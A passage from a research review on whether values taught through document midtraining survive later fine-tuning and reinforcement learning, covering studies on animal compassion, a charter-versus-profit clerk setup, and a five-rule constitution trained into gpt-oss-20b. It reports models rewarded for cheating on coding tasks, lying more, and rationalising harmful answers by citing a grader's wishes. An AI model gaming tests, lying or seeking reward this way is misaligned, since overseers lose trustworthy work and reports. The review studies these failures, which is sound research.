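Later training can also weaken a value unrelated to its content. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose compassion for animals because ordinary post-training rarely deals with it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 machine-written documents, and it scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals. A version trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. After 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, the advantage had disappeared. The documents totaled only about 5 million tokens, so the effect of a larger set might have lasted longer.

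The effect of later training seems to depend on its subject. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on similar documents and fine-tuned one copy on general helpfulness examples and another on coding examples. The model scored 60.2% on the English questions about animals before fine-tuning, 35.7% after helpfulness training and 65.2% after coding training.

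Reinforcement learning lowered the scores further. On the full set of questions in several languages, the starting model scored about 44%, going by its separate English and non-English results. The copy trained on coding scored 30.3%, and the copy trained for helpfulness scored 15.4%. Coding training therefore did not preserve the value here either, though it weakened it less than helpfulness training did.

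The helpfulness reward came from a public reward model, which makes this experiment the closest of these studies to preference training. But the coding copy had a different reward model, so the subject of the prompts may not explain the whole gap. All the copies had also trained on the compassion documents, so the experiment cannot separate the loss of a taught value from a general decline in the answers. Helpfulness SFT also did worse than coding SFT on English questions about wider moral dilemmas (46.4% against 71.9%), which suggests a general decline.

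The results for honesty are mixed. On the animal questions, the model's score for epistemic humility fell from 100% to 50% after helpfulness SFT but did not change after coding SFT. On the wider dilemmas, the model scored higher for intellectual humility after helpfulness training (73.3%) than after coding training (40.0%). Each score covers one part of a small test, and neither measures whether a model says what it believes.

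### How few conflicting examples it takes

Preference data contradict early teaching more directly when raters choose "Yes, Sydney" over a correction. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) measured how much contradiction a taught motive can withstand. In its invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter sets out rules for sharing the work fairly and never mentions cost, while a clerk who wants to maximise profit picks the cheapest crew.

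The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. After general instruction tuning, they trained it on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. On voyages where the two pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks, and then on the same examples, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents determined which motive each model learned from the examples, much as Li and colleagues had found in their cheese experiment.

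The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with assignments in which the clerk broke the charter to save money. The charter-trained model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. When the same share of examples favoured the charter, the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

Such a small share can have this effect because the other 98% of the examples fit both motives equally well. If a learner treated each example as evidence, those examples would leave the odds between the motives unchanged, and only the 164 contrary examples would count. A fall from 90% to 13% divides the odds of following the charter by about 60, which requires a change of only about 2.5% per contrary example. Fine-tuning does not literally work this way, but the calculation shows why the total number of examples is a poor guide to how well a motive is protected.

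The same reasoning applies to honesty. Thousands of votes for "Yes, Canberra", an answer that is both accurate and agreeable, would neither weaken nor reinforce what a model had learned early about honesty. A small number of votes endorsing a mistake could then determine whether the model stays honest. Real preference data also contain pairs in which raters choose the correction, but balanced data would not necessarily protect what the model had learned. When Baines and colleagues mixed 80% ambiguous examples with 10% favouring the charter motive and 10% favouring the profit motive, both motives weakened.

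Asking the model about its values did not reveal the change, because the charter-trained models with and without the contrary examples knew the rules equally well and endorsed the charter at similar rates in conversation. As the charter's choice of crew became more expensive, the model without contrary examples kept following the charter, while the model with them followed it much less often. A developer who tested a model like the second one by interviewing it, or only in cases where the charter's choice cost little extra, would get a misleadingly good result.

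The documents were also weak at teaching rules that the later examples did not demonstrate. When the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. In a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, compliance rose only from 26% to 37%. These gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses instead of giving worked examples of them. In a separate test with an invented programming language, fine-tuning made the models less likely to follow rules that appeared only in the documents. A document that praises honesty in general terms may therefore be less effective than one that shows an assistant correcting a particular kind of mistake.

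Reinforcement learning weakened the taught motive even without contrary examples. The researchers midtrained a base version of Gemma 4 26B and added the resulting parameter changes to the finished chat model. After SFT on ambiguous assignments, the charter-trained model followed the charter 34 points more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments, the difference was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. Finding the lowest price is simpler than applying the charter, so the models may have learned to do that first during reinforcement learning.

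When the model reasoned before answering, the documents had a moderate effect that shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had failed to remember some rules or was ignoring them. Most of their results come from a single training run per condition, and their main setting is artificial.

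### Honesty as one of the taught rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, come closest to testing whether taught honesty survives opposing rewards. They wrote a constitution with five rules, one of which forbade stating falsehoods, misleading by omission and overstating confidence. The other four told the model to avoid harm, avoid gaming evaluations, prefer certain cheeses and prefer America. They wrote one version that only stated the rules, a second that said the model must follow them because the constitution assigned them, and a third that justified the other rules by their benefit to America.

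The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on 25 million tokens of documents about the constitution, then on about 5,000 example answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward answers that another language model judged helpful and consistent with the constitution. They measured lying with the factual questions from MASK.

Lying fell after training on the documents and example answers, but returned close to its original rate after reinforcement learning, even though the judge was enforcing the honesty rule. A possible reason is that the judge saw only the final answer, so it could mark a false statement as a violation but could not tell whether the model believed it. The training questions were also mostly ordinary requests, without the pressure to lie that MASK applies.

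The researchers next applied two kinds of reward that conflicted with the constitution. One rewarded help with harmful requests worded in a particular way. The other rewarded success on coding tasks that the model could pass by cheating. For comparison, they trained some models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that they had not deliberately made easy to cheat on. The table shows lying rates for two versions of the constitution.

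| Training after the constitution stages | Rules assigned by the constitution | Rules justified by benefit to America |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 18.2% |
| Ordinary bug-fixing | 25.2% | 22.7% |
| Coding tasks that reward cheating | 29.4% | 20.0% |

Training on ordinary bug-fixing raised lying in both models. In the model whose rules served America, it raised lying more than training that rewarded cheating did. Some of the loss of honesty must therefore come from further reinforcement learning on code, whatever it rewards. The bug-fixing figures come from one training run per model, so the differences between rows may be partly chance. They are still some evidence against the idea that coding is a safe subject for later training.

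The reward for harmful help had a different effect. It raised lying in the original gpt-oss-20b but barely did so in the models trained on the constitution. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that early training can protect honesty. The benefit was modest, though, because those models already lied about as often as the original before either received this reward. The reward also conflicted with the rule about harm, not the rule about honesty. Cheating on a coding task is closer to dishonesty, because the model presents unfinished work as finished. After being rewarded for such cheating, one of the two models lied considerably more.

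Training on the constitution did little to stop the rewarded behaviour. The original model's rate of harmful answers to reworded requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The constitution-trained models started at 1.4% or less and reached 60% in the same number of steps. By step 120, their rate was nearly as high as the original model's.

The odds formula can be used to estimate roughly how much of that delay a lower starting rate alone would produce. Going from 8% to 82% multiplies the odds by about 52. The same factor would take a model from 1.4% to about 42%, but the constitution-trained models reached 60%. They started at a lower rate and then changed at least as fast, with no sign that their training made them more resistant to change. The comparison is only approximate because the formula describes the end point of ideal training, not progress at a given step. A model trained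 without the rule about harm resisted for about as long as the others, which also suggests that the rule itself was not restraining the behaviour.

Continuing to reward models for following the constitution during the opposing training helped only a little. The share of harmful answers rose more slowly but still reached 65% by step 120. When these rewards were mixed into the coding training, they did not reduce cheating, even though some of the constitution questions were about gaming a measure of success. The models were learning to give principled answers in conversation while learning to cheat in a programming environment.

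Before 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models also argued that their rules did not cover the request. The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers. In a variant of the experiment, the user claimed to be one of the model's graders, and the reasoning before 94% of harmful answers cited the grader's wish for full answers. That resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3. A model taught to be honest might similarly decide that agreeing with a nervous user is an act of kindness that its honesty rule does not cover.

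Explaining the rules made little difference to these results, although Li and colleagues, and Anthropic in its work on Claude, had found that models generalise better from rules that come with reasons. Khursheed and colleagues justified the rules by national advantage, which is an odd reason to be honest. A more natural reason might have worked better.

### Why the results differ

The amount of text does not explain why these results conflict with the positive studies. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, close to the largest collection Anthropic reported in "Teaching Claude Why". Baines and colleagues trained some models on up to a billion tokens and found that the mix of later examples still influenced behaviour more than the number of documents. Small collections may explain why compassion for animals faded so quickly, and perhaps some of the results with gpt-oss-20b.

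The kind of training differed more. OpenAI's documents were stories about AI systems facing dilemmas, and the model's later training was unrelated to them. Anthropic's documents explained a constitution and were followed by chat examples of an assistant acting on it. The gpt-oss-20b experiment also used examples that matched its documents, but the training on documents came after OpenAI had finished post-training the model, and it changed only a small set of added parameters. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether taught character survives opposing rewards, but a weaker test of whether teaching it early makes it more durable.

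Whether early training lasts seems to depend most on whether the later training agrees with the documents. Anthropic's improvements lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. Models that OpenAI had trained in beneficial traits learned to give bad medical advice when fine-tuned to do so, but the damage spread less to other subjects. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that taught character partly survives outside the behaviour that the new reward targets, which fits these results. Even after training that rewarded cheating on code, their models gamed the scoring of written tasks about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did.

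If the pattern holds for sycophancy, preference training that rewards agreement would teach a model to agree, however honest it was at the start. Early training might still limit the spread to other kinds of dishonesty, for instance by keeping a model that has learned to flatter from also inventing sources or hiding its mistakes.

Results also depend on how closely a test resembles the training. The differences OpenAI found were clear on questions like those in the documents and hard to find elsewhere. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar problem at Anthropic, where alignment training often generalises poorly and efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's summary of experience, not an experiment, and it covers more than training on documents. It carries weight because Anthropic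 is one of the main users of document training and has reported some of the best results with it.

None of these studies used people's choices between answers as the reward. OpenAI's rewards came from automatic checks, and those in the gpt-oss-20b experiment came from language models and coding tests. Seawell and colleagues used existing reward models but did not test honesty, and Baines and colleagues did not use RLHF. The opposing rewards were also much more consistent than human raters are. In the gpt-oss-20b experiment, half the prompts contained the wording that triggered the reward for harmful help, and the model could cheat on every coding task. Raters who prefer an agreeing answer 55 times in 100 would put much weaker pressure on the model to agree, and many of their other choices would reward accuracy.
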